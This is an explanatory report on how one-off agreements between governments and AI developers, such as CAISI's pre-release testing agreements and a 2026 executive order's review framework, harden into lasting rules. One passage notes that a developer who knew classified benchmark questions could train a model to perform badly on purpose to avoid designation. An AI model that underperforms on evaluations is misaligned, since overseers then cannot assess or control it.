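# How one-off agreements between governments and AI companies become lasting rules

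## What these agreements are and how they can affect companies that never signed

A bespoke agreement is an arrangement a government body negotiates with one named company, or with a few, in place of a rule that applies to everyone. Governments have made many with AI developers since 2024. Some give government testers access to a model before its release, and others bring AI tools into ministries and armed forces. The practice predates these agreements. *The Dealmaking State* (Davidoff Solomon and Zaring, 2016) calls it governance by deal, in which a government carries out a programme through a series of customised bargains with private firms. Its main example is the financial crisis of 2008, when US officials rescued institutions one at a time on terms that varied from firm to firm. Officials put $30 billion of public support behind the sale of the bank Bear Stearns, while the insurer AIG's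 shareholders had to give up their interest in the company to the government.

A company that hasn't signed one of these agreements has no obligations under it. But its terms can still affect the company later if the agency offers the same text to the next firm, writes it into a standard contract, or persuades a legislature to enact it. A one-off agreement hardens when its terms come to bind or guide parties outside it, or outlast their original purpose. Some agreements harden and others lapse, depending partly on the legal form of the first deal.

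### The forms of agreement and their legal force

Seven forms cover most cases. The table gives the usual position, mainly in the United States, though individual agreements depart from it.

| Form | Who can enforce it | Is it public? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually nobody | Often, but by choice | On a stated date, or when either side stops cooperating |
| Research agreement | The parties, so far as its terms bind them | Often only a summary | When the project ends or a party gives notice |
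| Purchase contract | The government and the vendor | Spending data yes, full text often not | On completion or expiry, or when the government terminates it |
| Other transaction agreement | The government and the vendor, under dispute terms they negotiate | Spending data yes, text only in part | As the parties agree |
| Exemption or waiver | The agency, by withdrawing it | Usually, minus commercial secrets | On expiry or withdrawal, or when the underlying rule changes |
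| Condition on an approval | The approving agency, through penalties or loss of the approval | Usually, in the approval decision | On a stated date, or when the agency lifts it |
| Consent decree | The parties, through the court | Yes, on the court record | On a stated date, or when the court ends it |

A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) runs for 36 months. Under it, Google DeepMind is to give the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, priority technical access to its frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). The arrangement is explicitly voluntary and not legally binding, so the government would have no claim in court if the company withheld that access. The Australian Government (2026)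 signed a similar statement of intent with the AI developer Anthropic, which has no legal effect and does not limit comparable arrangements with other companies.

Research agreements set out who will do which work and who may use the results. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computation between organisations (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*). CAISI is housed in the standards agency NIST. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and CAISSI by autumn 2026. It also has agreements with AI developers for pre-deployment testing, in which the government evaluates a model before its public release. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, summarises the terms that Google DeepMind, Microsoft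 and xAI accepted but does not reproduce them. A fourth developer could learn from it what kind of cooperation CAISI wants, but would have to ask for the wording.

When a US agency buys something, it normally uses a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook with standard clauses on matters such as audits, costs and termination. An other transaction agreement is a contract outside those rules, but it is just as binding. The two sides start with a "blank sheet of paper", according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that officials can change or leave out clauses that an ordinary contract must contain, including those on intellectual property and disputes. Rivals also have less recourse, because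 GAO will not hear a protest about who won the award, though it will hear one that the agency should not have used this kind of agreement. Defence Department commitments under these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO. A company that wins a prototype agreement in competition and completes the prototype can receive the production work without competing again, so the terms of a small first deal can carry over into a large second one.

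Exemptions and conditions both depend on power that an agency already has over a company. An exemption or waiver lifts a duty that a general rule imposes. A condition adds a duty that the company must accept to get an approval it needs, such as for a merger or a new drug. The agency can withdraw the exemption or approval, so these promises tend to carry more weight than a memorandum.

A consent decree is a settlement between a government and a company that a court adopts as its order. Private parties and public bodies settle other disputes the same way, and much of the law comes from those cases. In *Local 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), a dispute over promotions in a fire department, the U.S. Supreme Court treated a decree as part contract and part judgment. A party that breaks a decree can face punishment for contempt of court. The Court also held that a decree may require more than a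 judge could have ordered after a trial, provided that it stays within the general scope of the case, serves the aims of the law on which the complaint was based, and does not itself break the law. The court that issued the decree can change it if the law or the facts change.

### Practical precedent

None of these forms is a precedent in the legal sense. A judge's ruling binds people outside the case because it establishes what the law requires of anyone in the same position, whereas a deal records what two parties were willing to accept. Under US consumer protection law, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wins an order after full litigation, it can sometimes enforce that order against companies that took no part in the case. Congress excluded consent orders, the agency's version of a settlement, from that power, as the Department of Justice noted in its 2008 brief in *Altria Group,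 Inc. v. Good*.

In that case, smokers had sued Altria over the word "light" on its cigarettes, and the company cited two FTC consent orders with other tobacco firms as proof that the government allowed the term. The Justice Department answered that a consent order binds only its parties and that only a party can use it as a defense. The Supreme Court let the smokers' suit go ahead. Outsiders can also challenge a settlement that hurts them. In *Martin v. Wilks* (1989), the Court allowed people who were not parties to a set of consent decrees to challenge promotions that a city made under them, though Congress later narrowed such challenges in employment cases.

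Yet people do follow earlier deals. When later negotiators, agencies or legislators treat an earlier arrangement as their starting point, it is a practical precedent, though it binds no court. The same brief describes one that began in 1970, when the FTC proposed a rule that would have made cigarette companies disclose tar and nicotine figures from a particular machine test. The leading manufacturers offered to disclose the figures voluntarily, and the FTC suspended its rulemaking and never resumed it. No regulation ever required the test. By 1978, however, the FTC was advising the manufacturer Lorillard that figures from any other method would confuse consumers, who had grown used to this one. The advice did not bind Lorillard either, but a company that ignored it would have risked a complaint of deceptive advertising.

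AI agreements show a milder kind of copying. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, signed in February 2025, states that it is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The government used the same words in its memorandum with OpenAI that July and in another with Cohere, a Canadian developer. A template is an earlier agreement whose wording later ones reuse. This example is limited evidence, because the shared sentence is legal boilerplate and the companies' actual undertakings differ, but it does show that officials draw on the previous agreement when they draft the next.

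### The steps of hardening

A deal that hardens fully passes through five steps.

1. A first deal: an agency and one company settle terms that affect only themselves.
2. Reuse with other firms: the agency brings the first text to the next negotiation. The newcomer can refuse or bargain, but from wording that a competitor helped to write.
3. A standard form: the agency stops drafting afresh and hands every company the same document or clause.
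4. An official policy or regulation: a policy instructs officials to insist on the terms, so it reaches any company that wants to deal with them. A regulation binds companies directly, whether or not they sign anything.
5. A statute: the legislature enacts the terms, and from then on only the legislature can remove them.

The other transaction agreement followed a similar path, although it was a way of contracting that became standard, not the terms of one contract. In 1989 Congress gave the authority to use these agreements to a single defence research agency, temporarily and for research only. It later made the authority permanent and extended it to the whole department. As late as the fiscal 1999 defence legislation, Congress wanted the authority kept for "exceptional cases", according to the Congressional Research Service. In the fiscal 2018 defence act, Congress told the department to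 prefer these agreements for science, technology and prototyping work. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for one of the department's main routes to buying software.

Few arrangements progress so steadily. Some skip steps, as in 2008, when the US government first made ad hoc rescues and then asked Congress for comprehensive legislation. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring trace that sequence in an earlier article, whose abstract appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Davidoff & Zaring on the government's response to the financial crisis*. An arrangement can also stop partway and prevent a rule from being written, as the cigarette companies' voluntary programme did. It can also change under a new government. CAISI made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according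 to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Some arrangements are reversed. GAO examined 18 weapon systems that had begun under flexible prototype agreements and found that ten planned to return to standard contracts for production, partly because officials wanted a clearer view of the contractors' costs.

Terms can also spread from one part of government to another. According to NIST, CAISI has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI systems during federal procurement. A company that never signed a testing agreement may therefore encounter CAISI's methods when it tries to sell AI systems to the federal government.

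### Why governments and companies choose deals

Officials most readily cite speed as the reason for making these agreements. A deal doesn't need the published proposal and public comment period that a US regulation normally requires. The time saved is sometimes less than it sounds. One Air Force official praised other transaction agreements for avoiding years of contract protests, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Government Accountability Office must decide a protest within 100 days and settles 70 per cent of them in under 60.

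Often the agency also lacks the power to give orders. When CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements in 2024, no US statute required developers to hand over models for testing before release, so it could only ask. Expertise is scarce too, and much of it is inside the companies. Secrecy matters most in security work. According to NIST's announcement, developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Neither side would want to work out such details in a public rulemaking.

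In return, companies learn what one part of the government expects of them and get a chance to win government business. Under the UK memorandum, for example, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for UK departments, Gemini being Google's family of AI models. Companies can also gain influence over later rules. In its passage on defence, the UK memorandum with Cohere lists "informing the development of policy positions" among possible joint activities. Companies may also hope to avoid something stricter. In 1970, the cigarette manufacturers offered their programme "in lieu of" a formal rule and told the FTC that any enforcement mechanism would be unacceptable to them.

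Davidoff Solomon and Zaring suggest that competitors who lose out from a deal often keep quiet because, even with good grounds to sue, they may prefer to ask for a deal of their own. If they are right, each deal creates demand for the next one, and the courts seldom get to examine any of them.

### Capture and lock-in

Regulatory capture is the consistent steering of regulation towards the interest of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Deals leave room for it because the company takes part in the negotiations, while the public and usually the company's competitors do not. A benefit to the company is weak evidence of capture, since a firm has no reason to sign an agreement that gives it nothing. The tests for capture look for a pattern and for a loss to the public. The cigarette case is borderline. According to the Justice Department's brief, a 1975 study for the manufacturer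 found that people smoking Marlboro Lights took larger puffs and inhaled no less smoke. The company withheld the study when the FTC asked about this behaviour in 1983, and in 1998 it joined three other firms in opposing any change to the machine test. The department was arguing on the smokers' side, though it drew on the company's own documents. They show most clearly that the regulator depended on the industry for facts and did not get them, which can lead an agency to serve an industry without meaning to.

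Lock-in occurs when changing an arrangement costs more than keeping it, even if a better one exists. It can happen without anyone intending it. Staff learn one system, other contracts come to refer to it, and leaving becomes a little more expensive each year. Economists have built formal models of how a small early lead can grow in this way. Tech Policy Press' *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech With New OpenAI Partnership* raises a worry of this sort about Britain, where the government was signing non-binding partnerships with American AI firms in the same month that it arranged free Google Cloud training for civil servants. The memorandum with Google DeepMind rules out any advantage for the company in future competitions for contracts, but that would do little about the cost of retraining a department that already knows one supplier's tools. Lock-in is a separate problem from capture, because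 even an agreement that served the public well when officials signed it can become too expensive to replace.

AI agreements are only a few years old, so longer-term evidence of how such agreements become lasting rules has to come from other industries. In telecommunications, US authorities settled repeatedly with one dominant telephone company over most of a century. However, that company ran a physical monopoly network, while several AI developers compete and replace their models within months. In medicines, regulators have negotiated with companies over one product at a time for decades and have left a detailed record. But a drug stays chemically the same after approval and its maker cannot lawfully sell it without permission, and neither is generally true of an AI model.

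## Why early agreements are copied and become costly to change

When an agency that has signed one agreement negotiates the next, it and the company may reuse the existing text, even though the agency could write a new draft and the company could ask for different terms. Three bodies of research help explain why. Economists and political scientists have modelled choices that become more attractive as more people make them. Legal scholars have asked why lawyers keep contract wording that no longer works. Other economists have studied companies that restrain themselves to avoid a new law. These explanations differ on which agreements are likely to last and what would cause them to be replaced.

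### Increasing returns

A choice has increasing returns if its benefits grow as more people make it. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) used this idea to explain why political arrangements persist. Each step makes another step in the same direction more likely, because switching to an alternative that once looked just as good keeps getting harder.

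The usual illustration is an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. To apply the urn to agreements, suppose that one company has signed template A and another has signed template B, and that each new signatory picks a template with probability equal to its current share. The first newcomer picks A with probability 1/2. If it does, A accounts for two of the three agreements, so the second newcomer picks A with probability 2/3. If that company also picks A, the probability for the third is 3/4. The chance that all three pick A is therefore:

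1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

If each company ignored the others and chose by coin toss, the chance would be 1/8. Early choices also change the shares far more than late ones. The first newcomer changes A's share from one half to two thirds or one third, while the hundredth changes it by less than one percentage point.

In the urn model, A's long-run share of the agreements is equally likely to settle anywhere between zero and 100 per cent, so neither template has to win. This is because, after any number of newcomers, every possible count of those who picked A is equally likely. After three newcomers, for example, the chances that none, one, two or all of them have picked A are 1/4 each. The chance that either template ends up with more than 90 per cent of the agreements is only one in five.

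One template dominates fully only if returns are stronger. If a template's pull is proportional to the square of its number of users, the chance that the first three newcomers all pick A rises to 1/2 × 4/5 × 9/10, or 36 per cent, and eventually every new signatory picks the same template. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* shows more generally that one option gets all but a finite number of the choices if an option's pull grows faster than its number of users, while the shares even out if it grows more slowly.

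Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, pointed out another limit of the urn. Its state depends on how many times each option has been chosen, not on the order. Three As followed by a B are as likely as a B followed by three As (1/20 each), and both leave the urn in the same state. So the urn cannot support a claim that the first agreement matters because it was first. For being first to matter, Page argued, something has to build up around an arrangement over time, such as routines, relationships or ways of thinking. In an agency, this could be a training course or internal guidance that staff wrote using the first agreement.

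Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled how users choose between two technologies, A and B. Half the users prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each adopts one technology and keeps it. In the version that Puffert sets out in *Path Dependence*, the first user gets a payoff of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other. Each technology's payoff then rises by 1 for every ten earlier adoptions. At first all users pick their favourite, and the lead shifts back and forth by chance. But once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even users who prefer B get more from A, so everyone picks A from then on and its lead keeps growing. In an earlier version of the argument, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) proved that when returns rise steadily like this, one technology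 is certain to take over the market, though nobody can tell beforehand which. If the returns level off, both can survive.

The winner need not be the better option. Puffert reproduces a second example from Arthur, in which all users have the same tastes and B improves faster than A:

| Earlier adoptions of the same technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
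| Payoff from B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first user chooses A because its payoff is 10, compared with 4 for B. Each adoption makes A slightly better and leaves B unchanged, so every later user chooses A too. Each choice is sensible when it is made, but the user who arrives after 90 adoptions gets 19 from A, when B would have given 31 by then if everyone had started with it. Correcting the outcome also becomes more expensive over time. A subsidy of just over 6 would have drawn the first user to B, but after 90 adoptions of A, it would take just over 15 to attract a single user.

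Arthur traced increasing returns to four conditions, and Pierson argued that they are at least as common in politics as in technology. All four could apply to government agreements:

- **Set-up costs.** An agency that has built a secure facility around one testing procedure can use it again cheaply.
- **Learning.** Staff work faster with a document they know.
- **Coordination.** Two agencies can share results more easily if their agreements define the same things in the same way.
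- **Expectations.** A company that expects a text to become the standard has a reason to accept it early.

Pierson added a cause that is not in Arthur's model. People who hold political authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, so a small early advantage in power may grow. Markets also correct mistakes more readily than politics does, because a firm with a better product can take customers from its competitors, while few political institutions face a rival that can replace them.

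The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that inferior options survive for long. They argued that people with some foresight will avoid them, and that the owner of a superior technology can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. They also disputed the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. According to Puffert, they showed that the evidence for a much faster rival layout came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at between 2 and 6 per cent. Pierson replied that the argument hardly applies to institutions, because an investor cannot patent a better one and collect the profits. This reply is persuasive for agreements between companies and governments, since no company could charge its rivals for a better testing agreement. However, the buyers of typewriters were scattered, while the agency is a party to every one of its deals.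 It could provide the sort of coordination that Liebowitz and Margolis had in mind by offering a new text to all its signatories at once.

It is also hard to prove that a rival technology could have won. Petrol cars benefited from increasing returns, and Arthur thought that steam, with equal development, might have been the better technology. Page thought petrol's returns were so much greater than those of steam or electricity that it would have won every time if history were repeated. With a widely copied agreement, it is similarly hard to tell whether the first text spread because it came first or because it was the best available.

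### Reused contract wording

Contracts resemble government agreements more closely than keyboards do. *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)* (Kahan and Klausner, 1997) applies the idea of increasing returns to standard contract terms and distinguishes learning effects from network effects. Learning effects come from past use, since earlier lawyers have found the gaps in a clause and a court may have ruled on what it means. Network effects come from current and future use by others, because a clause that many companies share will keep attracting rulings and advice. A lawyer who writes a better clause gives up both benefits, and competitors can copy the improvement for free.

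A simpler explanation is that standard terms survive because they suit most parties. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need a clause that no longer suits the parties. Gulati and Scott's *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* examines one in sovereign bonds, the debt that national governments sell to investors. The pari passu clause (Latin for "on equal footing") is supposed to ensure that a debtor's creditors rank equally. In 2000 a Belgian court interpreted it in a way that few in the market had expected, allowing a creditor who had refused a debt restructuring to stop a country from paying the creditors who had accepted. Neither borrowers nor lenders wanted this. In theory their lawyers should have rewritten the clause at once, because their job is to protect clients from such risks.

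Gulati and Scott examined more than a thousand sovereign debt contracts and interviewed over two hundred people, many of them lawyers who drafted such contracts. In the great majority of contracts issued after the ruling, the drafters made virtually no attempt to clarify the clause. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, reports that most of the practitioners had no coherent and consistent explanation of where the clause came from or what it was for.

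The study draws on both the contracts and accounts from the people who wrote them, so it is strong evidence that a term can outlive any reason for it. The cause is less certain. Gulati and Scott blamed the economics of large law firms, which depend on a high volume of transactions and leave lawyers little time to rethink a standard form. *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* (2014) accepts that the drafting was dysfunctional but disputes both their explanation and their remedy.

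Sovereign bond terms sometimes change. For many years, one common form let a borrower alter the payment terms only if every bondholder agreed. That standard began to change after market participants learned that borrowers could avoid this requirement with the consent of fewer holders. Smaller law firms tended to experiment first, and the dominant firms took the lead later, as a new standard emerged.

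This research applies only partly to AI agreements. Much of the value of a standard clause comes from court rulings, and courts are unlikely to rule on a memorandum that neither side can enforce. Drafters who copy a clause still save time and have the comfort of using words that someone has already approved. Legal boilerplate should therefore spread easily between memoranda while the companies' undertakings vary, as they do in the UK's memoranda. The theory fits purchasing clauses better, because many officials use them, vendors' lawyers learn them, and courts can rule on disputes about them.

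### Bargaining in the shadow of a law

Besides habit and convenience, a company may want an agreement to last because the alternative is a statute. Segerson and Miceli modelled a regulator and a polluter who negotiate while the legislature may impose its own rule in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), and published further work on the question in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). For example, a company that sees a 40 per cent chance of a law costing it 100 will accept an agreement that costs it up to 40. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, it will accept no more than 10. An agreement can also save both sides money because it gives the polluter more freedom over how to meet the target.

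*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) examines how a voluntary offer from a company can forestall a law. People who want a law have to organise, pay for campaigns and persuade legislators, so they will try only if the law is worth more to them than the effort. A company can therefore prevent the campaign by giving the public part of what it wants in advance. Suppose a statute would be worth 60 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 20. The public would gain a net 40, so a voluntary offer worth 40 is enough to forestall the statute, assuming that people accept when the two options are equal. The public is no worse off, and the company is better off if the offer costs it less than the statute would. The paper sets out the conditions under which self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are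 included.

Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used growth in conservation group membership as a sign that regulation had become more likely, and found that companies reduced their releases after membership grew. This supports the model, although membership is an indirect measure. Places where more people join conservation groups may also have more customers and employees who object to pollution, and companies could be responding to them rather than to the threat of regulation.

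The following example extends the published model and is not one of its results. Suppose that by the time the first agreement comes up for renewal, it has made a campaign harder to organise. Supporters have left because the problem seems to be under control, and the agency now defends an arrangement it helped to write. If the cost of organising has risen from 20 to 45, a statute still worth 60 to the public would bring a net gain of only 15. The company then needs to offer only 15, less than half of what it gave before.

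A first agreement can also lower the cost of organising. If it requires the company to publish test results that help legislators draft a law, that cost might fall to 10, and by the same arithmetic the company would have to offer 50 at renewal. Whether a deal blocks later rules or improves them may therefore depend on whether it makes campaigning for them harder or easier.

Other models are more favourable to agreements. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, competition between an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby determines how likely the legislature is to impose a limit on pollution. In that model, an agreement that improves welfare always emerges, and it is more efficient than the legal limit. The result is less favourable in the renewal example because the first deal raises the cost of the next campaign.

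Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, reviewed the theory and evidence on threats separately from voluntary schemes that rely on payments or market rewards, because threats raise distinct problems. Lawyers also dispute how far an agency should use threats, if at all. AI agreements often mix the two motives. A developer may sign because it fears a statute, because it wants government customers, or both, and a model of threats explains only the fear of a statute.

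### Deals where legal authority is thin

In an emergency, officials may have neither the time to legislate nor clear power to act without a new law. The US government was in that position during the 2008 financial rescues, the subject of Davidoff Solomon and Zaring's *Regulation by Deal* (2009). According to the abstract in The Volokh Conspiracy, a team made up largely of investment bankers pushed the limits of its statutory authority to arrange the rescues. *Transactional Administration* (2018) calls the crisis deals a necessary form of regulatory arbitrage, which means reaching a result by the route with the fewest legal duties. Those duties include holding a public comment period for regulations, paying for property that the government takes, and respecting shareholders' rights over what happens to their company. Negotiating allowed officials to avoid some of these duties.

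Scholars disagree about how much the law shaped these deals. Davidoff Solomon and Zaring thought that legal limits still constrained officials, who designed transactions to fit within them. Eric Posner, who introduced the draft on The Volokh Conspiracy, wrote that he and Adrian Vermeule instead saw "black and gray holes", areas where the law barely restrains the executive. If legal limits do shape deals, a new statute passed after a crisis should change which deals officials make and on what terms, but if the limits hardly matter, officials may go on dealing much as before.

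The crisis also showed how long an emergency deal can last. *After the Deal* (Davidoff Solomon and Zaring, 2014) traces what happened to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies that the government took over in September 2008. Six years later, shareholders were still fighting the government in court over the companies' future. The paper accepts that the crisis deals may have helped to save the economy, but finds that they broke with basic principles of corporate and administrative law.

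These cases help explain why officials make deals more than why others copy them, since the rescue terms varied from firm to firm. Officials in 2008 could also offer public money to companies that were about to fail, while an AI testing centre has no such leverage over a prosperous developer. But an agency with little authority does have a reason to renew a deal it dislikes. Unlike an agency with rulemaking power, it cannot let a poor agreement expire and write a regulation instead. The company knows that the agency would be left with nothing if the agreement ended.

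### What each explanation predicts

Almost any of these explanations could account for several companies signing the same text. The explanations differ more in what we would expect to happen when circumstances change. The table lists the evidence to look for in AI, telecommunications and medicines.

| Explanation | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | New signatories become more likely to take the leading text, and other rules and systems come to depend on it | Later companies depart from the text as readily as earlier ones did |
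| Reused wording | A clause survives after its purpose has gone, and its users cannot explain it | The parties promptly rewrite terms that prove faulty |
| Bargaining under threat | Companies offer more when a statute looks likely and less when the threat fades | Undertakings stay the same whatever the legislature does |
| Thin legal authority | Officials rely on deals where they cannot give orders, and less so once a statute gives them that power | Deals are just as common where the agency already has full power |

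A short run of similar agreements is only weak evidence that earlier agreements influence later ones. The chance that three newcomers in a row pick template A is 1/4 in the urn model and 1/8 if each tosses a coin, so the run is only twice as likely under the urn model. With only a handful of AI developers, counting similar agreements will not settle the question. Drafting records would be better evidence, because researchers could use them to check whether negotiators considered another text and why they rejected it. A sudden change from outside would also be better evidence, such as a court ruling, a new statute or a change of government like the one that led CAISI to renegotiate its first testing agreements.

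## How agreements to test AI models became a federal framework

In August 2024, CAISI had testing agreements with only OpenAI and Anthropic. Two years later, the US government had similar agreements with three more developers, a presidential order on access to models before release, and a written framework for arranging that access, though participation remained voluntary throughout.

| Date | Step | What carried over | What changed | Who gained authority |
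|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | First of their kind | Government testers get access to models before and after release | CAISI |
| By May 2026 | CAISI renegotiates both | Access before and after release | Terms follow the Trump administration's priorities | The Commerce Secretary |
| 5 May 2026 | Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | The same kinds of access | Three more companies take part | CAISI |
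| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access before release | A classified cyber benchmark, and a government role in choosing early users | The National Security Agency and three departments |
| August 2026 | The framework | The order's review window | A written procedure that the public cannot read | The White House and the agencies running it |

### From two companies to five

The 2024 agreements entitled the government to "access to major new models" before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements had no provision for telling the public about the tests, and they did not cover some frontier developers.

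The agreements also outlasted the AI policy of the administration that made them. President Trump rescinded President Biden's main order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, but CAISI kept the agreements and renegotiated them. A new president can revoke an order alone without immediately losing anything, whereas ending the agreements would have meant giving up access that the companies were still willing to provide.

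NIST attributes the new terms to directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and to the administration's AI Action Plan, but does not list the clauses that changed. Under Lutnick, CAISI became the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial systems.

NIST says the three agreements of May 2026 "build on" the first two. Like those, they cover testing before and after release. The weakened safeguards let testers find out what an attacker could do after getting around a model's refusals. If a model normally refuses to help with a cyberattack, testing the ordinary version mainly shows that the refusal works. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations and give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes.

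CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. The total includes evaluations done after release, so it doesn't show how many models the government evaluated before release.

These agreements look like the second step of hardening, in which an agreement is reused with other firms. But the evidence for copying is indirect, because none of the five texts is public. Outsiders can tell that the companies agreed to the same kinds of access, but not whether the wording is the same or who asked for changes.

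### What Executive Order 14409 added

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that would work as follows:

1. Agencies use a classified benchmark to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The director consults other officials first.
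3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The 30-day review period comes before a developer releases a model to partners, though news reports often described it as coming before public release. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 September and the public on 1 October, the review could start on 2 August, 60 days before the public launch. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

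The order kept voluntary early access but narrowed the testing. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general, while the order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Section 3 of the order does not mention tests after release. The order also gave the government a role in deciding who uses a model first, which NIST's summary of the CAISI agreements does not mention. That role could affect competition, because a company chosen as a partner can use the most capable models before its rivals.

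Authority also moved away from CAISI. The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments lead the work under section 3. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order never mentions CAISI. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but it does not take away powers officials have from other sources. About ten days after signing the order, the administration used one of those powers. AP (2026) reported that it issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using two models Anthropic had just unveiled, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic took both offline to comply. On 26 June the government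 let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again.

The same day, OpenAI said that at the administration's request it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. There were about 20 of them. OpenAI also gave its own safety reasons for a gradual release, but said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

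Both restrictions came before the agencies had finished the framework. They suggest that officials make deals not only because they lack the power to give orders. CAISI lacked that power, but its parent, the Commerce Department, had in effect just banned a product. Any developer deciding that summer whether to join a voluntary review would have known this, so its agreement would be weak evidence that it liked the terms.

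### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The government kept negotiating with companies in July. The talks covered benchmarks and timelines for releasing new models, and who should have access to them in the United States and abroad, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and the thresholds for designating a model are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House declined to release it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

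Officials previewed the framework to industry executives the next day. It exempted open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but officials were considering whether to include them later, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Some people in the industry felt afterward that they had received little guidance on how the process would work.

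A newcomer can normally read an earlier agreement, or at least a summary, before deciding what to ask for. Because this framework is secret, a newcomer would have to rely on officials or on competitors who had seen the text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. If officials extend it to open-weight models, these developers will be subject to terms that only other companies had a chance to comment on.

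Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and the fact that the document is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. That distinction is sound. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them to avoid designation. Publishing the length of the review or, as some have proposed, criteria for choosing trusted partners would not create that problem. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed a public records request for the text.

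### Whether wide participation creates a duty

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in a note on the order that Section 3(c) may not keep the framework voluntary in practice, because voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". A standard of care is the level of caution the law expects from a reasonable company. A company that falls below it and causes harm can be liable for negligence.

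The disclaimer in section 3(c) does not defeat this argument because it restricts government agencies, while a negligence claim usually comes from the person harmed. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, but the claimant would not need to enforce it. They would sue under ordinary negligence law and cite the framework only as evidence of what careful developers do.

US courts consider industry practice in negligence cases but do not treat it as decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio receivers, even though most tug owners did not supply them. Whether a developer took part in the federal review would therefore not by itself decide a negligence case against it.

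For now, the framework would be weak evidence of a standard. A claimant would have to show what participants do, but the procedure is unpublished and the thresholds are classified. Open-weight developers are exempt, so a claimant would also find it hard to present the review as the practice of the whole industry. The review concerns cyber capabilities, so it has little bearing on, for example, a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

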